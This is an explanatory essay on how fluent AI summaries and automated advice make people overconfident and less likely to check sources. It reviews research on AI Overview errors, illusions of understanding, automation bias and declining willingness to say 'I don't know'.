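# The Illusion of Clarity: How Automatic Summaries Can Make Readers Overconfident and Less Likely to Check the Source

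## What the illusion of clarity means and when checking a source is worthwhile

People who look something up online now often read an answer before they see any source for it. Google puts an AI Overview at the top of some search result pages, and other companies build definitions, summaries and short replies into news sites, chatbots and document readers. These texts save time and are usually right, but because they are easy to read, they can make readers feel they have understood more than they have. "Illusion of clarity" is a name for that feeling.

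The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article from 2026, opens with the story of Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto. Late in 2025, he saw a news story implying that the wrestler Hulk Hogan was dead and asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Punwasi noticed the mistake because a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death appeared directly below the summary. A reader who stopped at the summary would have left sure that Hogan was alive.

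"The illusion of clarity" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. Ness Labs' newsletter essay *The Illusion of Clarity* presents it as the writer's own label for overestimating how well one understands something, whether a text or an everyday object such as a zip or a toilet. *The seductions of clarity*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, comes closer to a theory. Nguyen distinguishes understanding, a successful grasp of parts of the world and how they relate, from the sense of clarity, the experience that accompanies it. Because people have limited attention, they need some cue that they have thought about a matter enough. Nguyen proposes, as a plausible hypothesis rather than an experimental result, that the sense of clarity is one such cue, so people keep inquiring while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear. Much of the essay concerns people who fake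 clarity on purpose, such as promoters of conspiracy theories, but Nguyen allows that an environment can have the same effect without anybody intending it, which is probably the case with a search page.

### Copied text and newly written text

Some of this ready-made text is extracted, meaning that software copies a definition, snippet or answer from a source. The words are the original author's, so the risk is mainly that the software left out something important, such as a condition in the sentence before. A generated summary, however, is written by a language model in new words from one or more sources, and it can contain statements that appear in none of them.

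Google's AI Overviews are summaries generated by a version of its Gemini model, which works alongside the search ranking and attaches links to the pages it draws on, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) call the change a move from navigation, where people choose among sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer. They repeat an example in which a Google AI answer stated that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection, although the study behind it had found the higher risk in women who opted out of abortion. A reader could understand this answer perfectly and still believe the opposite of what the study found.

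### Four things that people often confuse

When someone goes wrong after reading a summary, it matters exactly how. The problem may lie in how much the reader understands, how much they feel they understand, whether they open the source, or whether they accept an error. Each of these can change while the others stay the same, so we learn little about the rest from a study that measures only one.

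People can feel they understand something when they understand almost none of it. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, a psychology paper, Americans who knew no Chinese listened to Mandarin speakers and believed they grasped the speakers' intentions much better than they did. Simpler writing can also increase the feeling of understanding. *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) compared the statements of significance that the journal PNAS prints with its papers to simpler versions written by a GPT model. On seven-point scales, readers rated the simpler versions about one and a half points higher for both clarity and their own understanding. The researchers left testing actual understanding to a later study, so the gain in understanding reported here could be real or illusory.

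Readers' understanding can also improve without a change in their confidence. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave 20 people medical notes together with GPT-4 summaries of them, some of which contained real errors by the model. On questions about the faulty summaries, readers got 12.5% of answers right with the plain summary and 70% right when hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Their confidence did not change significantly. The study is small, but the gap is large. Readers had the source in front of them both times, so access alone was not enough for them to answer accurately.

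Searching for a source may not make readers more accurate. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Ordinary web searching did not predict higher accuracy, although consulting another AI tool did. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. The researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a diligent searcher could easily find the same mistake again. People also agreed more often with wrong answers when the chatbot had a warm tone and used emojis. Whether people checked at all depended mainly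 on the person, since some always did and others never did.

Punwasi's case runs the opposite way. He doubted a false answer on the strength of a headline that he could read without opening anything.

### Calibration, overreliance and underreliance

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who gives ten answers with 80% confidence and gets eight right is well calibrated on those ten. The readers of the medical notes were about equally confident when they got one answer in eight right and when they got seven in ten right, so they cannot have been well calibrated both times.

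Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust differs from both because it is an attitude, which may not show in what a person does. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as typically unintentional. One explanation for it is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. High accuracy can hide overreliance, because a person who accepts everything from a very good system will do well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, classes such behavior as mere compliance. Appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference.

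Relying too little on AI is sometimes a larger error than relying on it too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had initially been right. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious could lose more correct answers than it saves.

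### When checking pays

That leaves the question of how much checking a sensible reader would do. Let p be the chance that a text contains an error that matters, d the chance that checking reveals it, L the loss that the reader then avoids, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. A reader who doesn't check faces an expected loss of p × L. A reader who does check pays c for certain and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second sum is smaller than the first when

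p × d × L > c

Suppose a summary of a shop's refund policy might contain an error that would take 100 minutes to put right, and reading the policy itself takes 2 minutes. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.8, checking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes on average, so it is worth the 2 minutes. If the reader believes that p is only 0.01, the expected saving falls to 0.8 minutes and skipping the check seems sensible, although only the reader's belief has changed. The tipping point is an error rate of 0.025, or one in forty.

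This mistake loses the reader an average of 2 minutes per summary, and it is hard to notice because skipping the check does no harm 19 times in 20. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the true rate is 0.01 but the reader fears it is 0.05, each check takes 2 minutes and saves only 0.8 minutes on average.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a fuller version of the same trade-off, in which a worker can do a task, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. Here L is a net figure, because a worker who finds an error has to spend effort redoing the task and may fail at it. Each additional unit of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the one before and is more burdensome, so the first moment of checking is the most worthwhile. If the burden of even that moment outweighs its expected benefit, the worker does best not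 to check at all. Huang and colleagues reach this result for a worker with accurate beliefs and no psychological bias.

L depends on the reader, not the text, so no single amount of checking is right for a given summary. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, an economic model from 2025, gives one type of user a loss of 1.5 from a wrong answer and another type a loss of 10. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for casual explanations, and gives readers a limited supply of effort that each check reduces.

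### Rough values from real summaries

The best basis for estimating p is the work of Xu and colleagues, who split AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with its cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve, did not address another 7.0%. In total, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported, meaning that the cited source did not bear them out, whether or not they were true. The AI start-up Oumi, which tested Google for The New York Times, found 91% of answers accurate across 4,326 searches in February 2026. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble what people search for.

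A p of 0.05 is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for a single claim, though many errors won't matter to a given reader. The risk is higher for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. If an answer made ten claims, each contradicted at the 4.1% rate, the chance of at least one bad claim would be about 34% if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure.

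The value of d varies widely. When a user asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's Overview answered that there was no record of it but linked to the organisation's own page, which listed him, so one click would reveal the error. For a question about when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. Of its three links, one didn't give the date, one was vague and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. Oumi found that 56% of Google's correct answers in February linked to pages that did not fully support them. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in the refund example, checking saves 1.5 minutes but takes 2, so when links are poor, even a reader who knows the true error rate can reasonably decide not to click.

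Experts also have trouble catching errors (d). Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's work on 38 diagnostic cases and estimated that the clinician's checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate is based on a difference of one case between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as a measurement of how many errors clinicians catch.

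One estimate of c comes from Kambhamettu and colleagues, who had physicians validate summaries of about 150 words, and their links, against notes of about 300 words. Each pair typically took 10 to 25 minutes, including proposed corrections. At p = 0.05 and d = 0.8, a check that long is worthwhile only if it averts a loss worth more than 250 to 625 minutes.

### Good reasons and bad estimates

People's reasons for not checking follow the rule fairly closely. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% reported doing it at least sometimes. They may be overstating how often they check, since the clicks that researchers record on search pages are much rarer. Some who did not check used AI only for unimportant things (a small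 L). Others found it "usually pretty accurate" (a small p) or objected that checking was "an extra step" (a large c). Not checking is often reasonable when the question is trivial and the tool is mostly reliable.

The harm arises when the reader's estimates are wrong, and an easy text can distort them. Few readers work out p. Most rely on cues, and if Nguyen is right, clarity is one of them. It is a poor cue for generated summaries because a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. In the survey, 11% checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but Kelley and colleagues point out that this trigger fails when the only errors are hard to spot. One respondent checked at first but came to trust the answers after long use. That trust is reasonable while the checks continue, but after they stop, a month without noticing an error shows only that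 there were no obvious ones.

Readers can misjudge their own understanding even when a summary contains no errors. If they feel they have grasped the matter, they may advise a friend or sign a contract based on the summary, which they would hesitate to do if they knew they had only the gist. L then grows without the reader reconsidering whether to check. Agreement between texts can strengthen this feeling of understanding. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people shopping with AI summaries and user reviews were less likely to want more information when the two agreed, even though a summary of customers' opinions is hardly independent evidence of them.

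In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate too much, and the quality of their work falls in more cases. Workers who underestimate it do more by hand and miss some of the gains. Accurate beliefs do not protect everyone, because workers weigh their own losses, and an employer or client may lose far more from the same unchecked page.

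## Explanations, easy texts and web searches that make people overrate what they know

Readers decide whether to check a summary partly by judging how well they have understood it. Psychologists began testing that judgement decades before AI summaries existed, and in most of their experiments people overestimated their understanding. The experiments used short expository texts, household devices, popular science and ordinary web searches, so some results apply to summaries much more directly than others.

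### Contradictions that readers missed

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students three texts each, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and media politics. Two of the three ended with a pair of sentences that contradicted each other. The text on media politics, for example, explained "the erratic changes in the opinions of the electorate" and then gave the same explanation for "this stability".

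The students knew what to look for. The researchers had told them that a text might contain contradictions, asked them to write down any they found, and gone through a practice text that had two. After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction and still gave a rating of 3 or 4. The share of students who did so depended on the length of the text and the wording of the last sentence:

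| Length of text | Contradiction worded as something already mentioned | Contradiction worded as new information |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 6% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | 23% | 51% |

The wording probably matters because readers take a phrase such as "this stability" to refer to something they have already read, so they look for it in the earlier text and notice the contradiction. The other version of the sentence ended "thus stabilizing political opinions", which reads like a new conclusion, so readers add it to what they know without looking back. Extra paragraphs give a sentence more earlier ideas to connect to, which makes the contradiction easier to miss.

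With three paragraphs and the "new" wording, 29 of 47 students missed the contradiction, and 24 of those 29 rated their understanding highly. So did 16 of the 18 who found it. Those 16 could fairly claim to have understood the text, but the ratings clearly had little to do with whether students had noticed the contradiction.

Telling people that a text might be hard did not help much either. In an unpublished pilot study, the researchers described some versions of their 1,600-word text as difficult. Even so, 95% of readers were confident they understood the final passage, which conflicted with what came before, although only 47% had been confident about the middle passage.

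Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers do not monitor their understanding closely. They assume they are following the text until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a phrase that refers to something the text never mentioned. Assuming this takes almost no effort and is usually reasonable.

The same explanation fits generated summaries well, since smooth, simple prose gives readers few signs that something is wrong. Summary readers are worse off than the students in one respect, because any conflict is usually between the summary and a source that isn't on the screen, so reading the summary carefully won't reveal it. But the 51% figure doesn't apply to summaries, because they are short and the students who read a single paragraph were fooled far less often.

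### Devices that people cannot explain

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied a related mistake, which they named the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on why some people are more prone to it, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. After trying to explain the items, they rated their understanding lower. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but researchers have since reported the effect in children and in novice and expert adults.

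People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Someone who tries to recall a capital finds out at once whether they know it, but people rarely have to explain fully how a zip works.

Some of the drop in ratings may come from how people read the first question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argue that people misread it, which inflates the apparent illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points to a likely confusion between knowing how to use a thing and knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker normally wants to pair a phone with it, not learn about short-range radio waves. If participants read the first question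 that way, their lower ratings later partly reflect a better understanding of what the researchers were asking.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their existing understanding of zips without reading anything first, so the experiment only suggests what might happen after someone reads a summary. Readers can still test themselves in a similar way by putting the summary away and trying to write out the steps, and they will often find that some are missing.

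### Simpler science and more confident readers

Research on the "easiness effect" comes closer, because its participants read texts written to be easy. *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) compared lay people's responses to popular science articles and to articles for experts. After the popular articles, readers trusted their own judgement more and had less desire to consult someone more knowledgeable, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. They also agreed more with the scientific claims. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that they did not feel completely sure of themselves. It reports the researchers' explanation that jargon and detail remind people that a topic is complex, and that without this reminder, people who understand a text conclude that its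 topic cannot be very complex.

Popular articles are easier to read than expert ones, but they may also leave out limitations or make a stronger case, and either could raise agreement. It is therefore unclear from the study how much of the effect comes from simple wording alone. This hardly matters in practice for summaries, which are usually both easier to read and less detailed than their sources.

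Media psychologists at the University of Cologne found a similar pattern with video summaries of scientific studies. Viewers understood the simpler videos better, found them more credible and became more confident that they could evaluate the studies themselves. The researchers tried warning viewers with a video about the easiness effect, but those who saw it still became overconfident, according to the teaching site tutor2u.

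Part of these viewers' confidence was justified, because they did understand the content better. But they overrated their ability to judge the research. Knowing what a study found does not enable someone to judge whether its sample was large enough or its control group suitable.

Part of the easiness effect also appears with AI-written text, since readers of the GPT-simplified significance statements described earlier felt that they understood more. Scharrer's readers also showed the other part, a weaker wish to ask an expert, and it is reasonable to extrapolate this to readers of AI summaries.

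### What searching adds

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on web searches. In the basic version, one group looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, while another group answered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, and the people who had searched rated themselves higher. They also chose images with more activity when asked which brain scan resembled their own brain at work. Fisher's explanation is that people treat information on the internet as if it were in their own heads.

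In four experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the finding that participants who searched online for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than those who read the same explanations without searching (*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*).

That makes the result harder to apply to summaries. If reading alone inflates confidence less than searching does, a summary that appears inside a document or a news app may do less harm than one that follows a search, as an AI Overview does. In their last experiment, Eliseev and Marsh showed some people a list of search results with short previews before the explanation, without letting them search. These people became as confident as the searchers. Seeing some of the content early seems to make the full explanation feel familiar. An AI Overview could give readers a similar preview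 before they open a page, though the experiment did not include one.

#### What became of the "Google effect"

People often mention these studies together with the "Google effect" on memory, which has a much weaker record. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported two main findings from four experiments: people remembered less of what they expected to be able to look up later, and hard trivia questions made them think of the internet. The second finding came from a color-naming task, in which participants were slower to name the ink color of words such as "Google" when they had just faced hard questions.

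Camerer and colleagues repeated the color-naming experiment in 2018 as part of a large replication project. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public record of replications, gives p-values of 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds together. The result was therefore far from significant, although the estimated effect was in the same direction as the original. Sparrow objected that the replication repeated words, made participants memorize a number once per block instead of once per word, and used computer terms from 2006.

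*No conclusive evidence* (2020) describes another attempt in Berlin that took these objections into account. The team tested 117 people with a new set of German words, each shown only once, and analyzed the results of 89 participants after setting an age limit it had not planned. After hard questions, participants took 821 milliseconds to respond to computer terms and 825 to ordinary words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, and nine times more likely when the analysis included all 117 people.

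The memory finding has held up somewhat better. The Hechinger Report describes repeated failures to reproduce it, but the 2018 project it cites tested only the color-naming experiment. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced the memory effect when a practice phase had shown participants that the computer saved files reliably, but not when it had shown that saving was unreliable. Gong and Yang's (2024) meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, found that people who know more are less susceptible to such effects.

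Even where experiments have found it, the Google effect is about what people remember, not whether they overrate their understanding. It resembles the decision to check a summary only in that people seem to put in less effort when they trust the machine.

### How a feeling of clarity can end an inquiry

Most of these experiments measured how people rate their own knowledge. Nguyen proposes that people stop inquiring once a matter seems clear, which would explain why their rating affects what they do next. Anything that makes a matter seem clear early can therefore make them stop sooner.

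Nguyen draws on research into fluency, the ease with which people process information. People are more willing to accept an idea if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. Nguyen does not regard this as foolish, and cites a Bayesian analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who conclude that fluency is a good guide to truth wherever true statements outnumber false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true statements rises.

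By that standard, readers of AI Overviews seem fairly safe, since most of the claims are right. But fluency can help a reader pick out the false ones only if false statements read less easily than true ones. Suppose that 90% of the sentences in some set of texts are true, and that true sentences read smoothly 90% of the time but false ones only 50% of the time, perhaps because careless researchers are also careless writers. The chance that a smooth sentence is true is then

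(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94

If a language model writes true and false sentences equally smoothly, the chance that a smooth sentence is true stays at 0.90. Readers are still right to expect most sentences to be true, but the smoothness of a particular sentence is no further evidence that it is true.

Nguyen accepts that fluency alone may not be enough to make someone abandon an important question. A more convincing imitation of understanding reproduces the whole experience, so that facts fall into place and a person can suddenly classify new cases and explain them to others. Conspiracy theories can provide this experience, and Nguyen quotes a flat-earther who now finds the universe "more manageable". Official statistics can provide it too. The Human Development Index reduces the quality of life in a country to a single score, which makes countries very easy to rank. Such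 measures resemble AI summaries more closely than conspiracy theories do, because institutions often adopt them for good administrative reasons. In both cases, the brevity that makes them useful can also make the subject seem simpler than it is.

An imitation of clarity needs to last only until the person stops looking. Nguyen compares it to a Potemkin village, where facades are enough as long as nobody tries to enter the houses. People can learn to distrust a feeling that has misled them, but only if they find out that it did. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges will see their bridges fall down, while someone with a bad theory of a complicated social question may never see such an obvious failure. The same is usually true of a reader who picks up a slightly wrong date or a recommendation without its conditions.

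There is little evidence that people stop for this reason. The closest support in these experiments comes from Scharrer and colleagues, who found that readers of easy articles had less desire to consult someone who knew more. That is a stated preference, which may not match what people do, and readers' better understanding of the easy articles could partly explain it.

Glenberg's explanation also competes with Nguyen's. If readers assume they understand until they meet a problem, they can stop inquiring without any feeling of clarity. If Nguyen is right, designers might help by making a summary feel less complete, for example by showing how much of the source it leaves out. If Glenberg is right, the summary would need to interrupt readers at the point where something may be wrong.

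### Scientists and AI explanations

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply this psychology to scientists. One role they consider for AI is an "oracle" that summarizes a literature too large for any person to read. They argue that scientists who rely on such tools may mistake the AI's knowledge of a subject for their own, which would be an illusion of explanatory depth. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test, or treat a tool as neutral when its output reflects the viewpoints of its designers and training data. Messeri and Crockett present this as a warning and did not run an experiment, so the strength of their argument depends on how well the earlier findings apply to scientists using AI.

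The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts more firmly that illusions of deep understanding will increase as outside information becomes easier to get. It suggests that people may believe they know whatever a search engine or an AI could quickly tell them, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) is not mainly worried that explanations are incomplete. All scientific explanations are incomplete, and a scientist who treats them as provisional knows they have gaps. Heck recommends preregistration, in which researchers commit to their predictions and analyses in advance, and formal modeling, which makes them spell out details that a verbal account can leave vague. A casual reader of a summary has no comparable routine for finding out what they have failed to understand.

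Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested AI explanations directly in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. Participants saw language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. However, participants were judging the models' answers, and a test of Messeri and Crockett's worry would also have to compare what readers think they understand with what they have learned.

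## Experiments in which people accept wrong advice from machines

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people judged how likely a machine's answer was to be right but did not have to act on it. In the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over much of the work of watching instruments, aviation researchers began studying what people do when a machine gives them wrong advice. Their term for the problem, automation bias, is now also used in research on medicine and chatbots and in the EU's AI Act.

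### Missed events and false instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had a computerized aid that displayed a message about these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and said the gauges and map were always accurate.

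The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. In six of these failures it displayed nothing, and a student who then did not respond made an omission error, which is missing an event because the machine did not flag it. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

In the other six cases, the aid displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Following such an instruction is a commission error, and students made an average of 3.92 out of a possible six, or 65%. Almost a quarter of them followed all six false instructions, and only one student followed none. The other group received no false instructions, so it has no comparable rate.

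Readers of summaries can make both commission errors, such as believing a false date in an AI Overview, and omission errors, such as never learning of an exception because the summary left it out. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since nothing in the text looks suspicious.

The students could have avoided every error by glancing at another part of the same screen. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing 82% when its instructions were right 94% of the time. Underestimating a machine's accuracy is evidently not enough to make people check it. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

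Professional pilots have made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine fire alert. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which people say they check what AI tells them.

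#### Whether the aid did more harm than good

Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. They got about 11 more right than the other group on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed.

This points to the main objection to experiments with planted errors. They show what happens when a machine is wrong, but whether people end up worse off also depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the machine is right, H the loss when it is wrong, and e the share of cases in which it is wrong. On average the machine improves accuracy if

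(1 − e) × G > e × H

or, rearranged, if e is smaller than G / (G + H). In the flight simulation, G was about 13 percentage points and H, averaged over both kinds of failure, about 52. The break-even point is therefore 13 / 65, or an error rate of 20%. The aid's actual rate was 12%.

The calculation assumes that students would treat a worse aid the same way. They would probably grow more suspicious of it, which would raise the break-even point. The calculation also gives all events equal weight, but outside the laboratory, wrongly stopping one engine can matter more than pressing many buttons on time.

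### Why people stop looking

People may make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence, or because they see it but give it less weight than the machine's message. According to Aviation Today, Skitka and colleagues suggested several reasons why either might happen. People like to save mental effort, they work less hard when they share a task (even with a computer), and they may treat a computer as an authority that knows better.

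In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automatic system too little. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. Earlier researchers had usually studied them separately and treated automation bias as a fault in decision making. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and a manual task competes with monitoring for their limited attention. They then give less attention to whatever seems to be running well. As long as they notice nothing going wrong, they have no reason to change this habit and may watch even less.

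In the flight simulation, the joystick task obviously competed for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey add that people can look at the right display and still miss the evidence because their mind is elsewhere. They found the problem in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. Skitka also tested teams in a second experiment with 144 students. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than students working alone, although both members were responsible for monitoring the instruments.

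People who read a summary rarely have to operate a joystick at the same time, but they usually have another task to get on with, which is why they looked the matter up. If attention is the main problem, convincing them that summaries contain mistakes may not help much, since the students already knew that their aid made mistakes.

### Physicians and planted errors

A physician who doubts a suggested diagnosis has to work through the case again, which takes more effort than the glance a student needed to check a gauge. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional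 reference sources, but did not have to. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases had flawed recommendations, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest.

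NEJM Clinician's *when ai steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Some of those who avoided the errors may therefore never have seen them. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the training protected them at all.

The objection about planted errors matters a great deal here because neither group worked without AI. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement for a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, wrongly describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted physicians. The comparison was with physicians whose AI advice was correct. The trial does not show whether physicians who received three bad recommendations out of six did worse than they would have done without AI.

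Physicians given flawed advice may even have done better than physicians given none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports an earlier trial in which 60 physicians with similar training worked with or without a language model. KAUST puts the improvement at 27.5 percentage points. If that gain applied to the later trial, a loss of 14 points would still leave physicians with flawed advice about 13 points ahead of those with none. The two trials may have differed too much for this comparison to be reliable, but it shows that the 14-point loss is a poor measure of net harm.

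But gains of this size are not typical. In a randomized trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did better on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later trial with a modest improvement and suggests that training may produce larger ones. If physicians gain almost nothing from good advice, G is close to zero, and even rare errors can make the tool harmful on balance. Underreliance therefore doesn't make overreliance less dangerous, because it removes the gains that would otherwise offset the errors.

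The largest losses come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the supposed product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

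| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The review warns against applying the figures to practice, partly because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI product. The table also compares results after right suggestions with results after wrong ones, so some of the gap may reflect the lack of correct help rather than harm from the wrong suggestions.

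### The disappearance of "I don't know"

The physicians had to diagnose each case, but someone with a casual question can leave it unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people that tested how AI advice affects this choice.

All participants received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants did not know which model it was.

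In the first experiment, people in the AI group could send each question to the live model. About 10% of requests failed, so the researchers used stored wrong answers from then on. Starting with the third experiment, they paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. In the fourth, they repeated this rule beside every question in case people had forgotten it. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an AI Overview does.

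| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (live AI) | No | 36% | 6% | not given | not given |
| Second (stored answers) | No | 44% | 3% | not given | not given |
| Third (confidence ratings) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third (confidence ratings) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (payment reminders) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
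| Fourth (payment reminders) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (automatic answers) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (automatic answers) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Hardly anyone with AI declined to answer. Without payment, people with AI were also right only about a third as often as people without it (9.2% compared with 27.5%). If they had used AI only where they would otherwise have written "I don't know", they would have got as many questions right as the other group. Some of them must therefore have accepted a wrong answer from the AI in place of a correct one they already had or could have worked out.

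Confidence, by contrast, was higher with AI. In the third experiment, without payment, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 among people with AI and 29.6 among people without it. Part of this gap may come from people who declined to answer and so had little to be confident about. But even if every declined question had received a confidence of zero, the questions that people without AI did answer would average only about 36.

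The people without AI were well calibrated on average. Their average confidence was about 30, and 28% of their answers were correct. With AI, average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points.

#### What payment changed

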